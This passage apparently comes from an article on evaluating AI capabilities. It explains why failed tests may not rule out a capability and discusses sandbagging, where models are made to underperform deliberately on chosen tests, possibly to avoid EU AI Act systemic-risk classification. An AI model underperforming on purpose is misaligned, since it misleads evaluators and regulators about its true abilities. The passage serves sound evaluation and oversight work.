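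If a decision requires at most a 1% chance that the model has the capacity, failed tests may not be enough, however many there are. The odds that the capacity is missing would have to reach 99 to 1. But if a decision-maker starts at even odds and there is a 5% chance that a shared fault would make even a capable model fail every test, the odds can't rise above 20 to 1. The evaluator would have to reduce the chance of such a fault to about 1%, for example by letting independent teams try to get the model to succeed with their own tools and training.

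Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, would be a fault of this kind. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers can program models to do badly on chosen tests. They also note that benchmarks will help determine which general-purpose models the EU's AI Act classifies as posing systemic risks. A developer wanting to avoid this classification would have a reason to prefer low scores, so regulators shouldn't rely only on tests that the developer runs.

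The estimate should stay the same whatever the stakes. In the planning example, the interval runs from −0.68 to 0.08. A company choosing software can reasonably use the middle of that range, while a safety team should prepare for the upper end, where the model plans as well as its general ability predicts.
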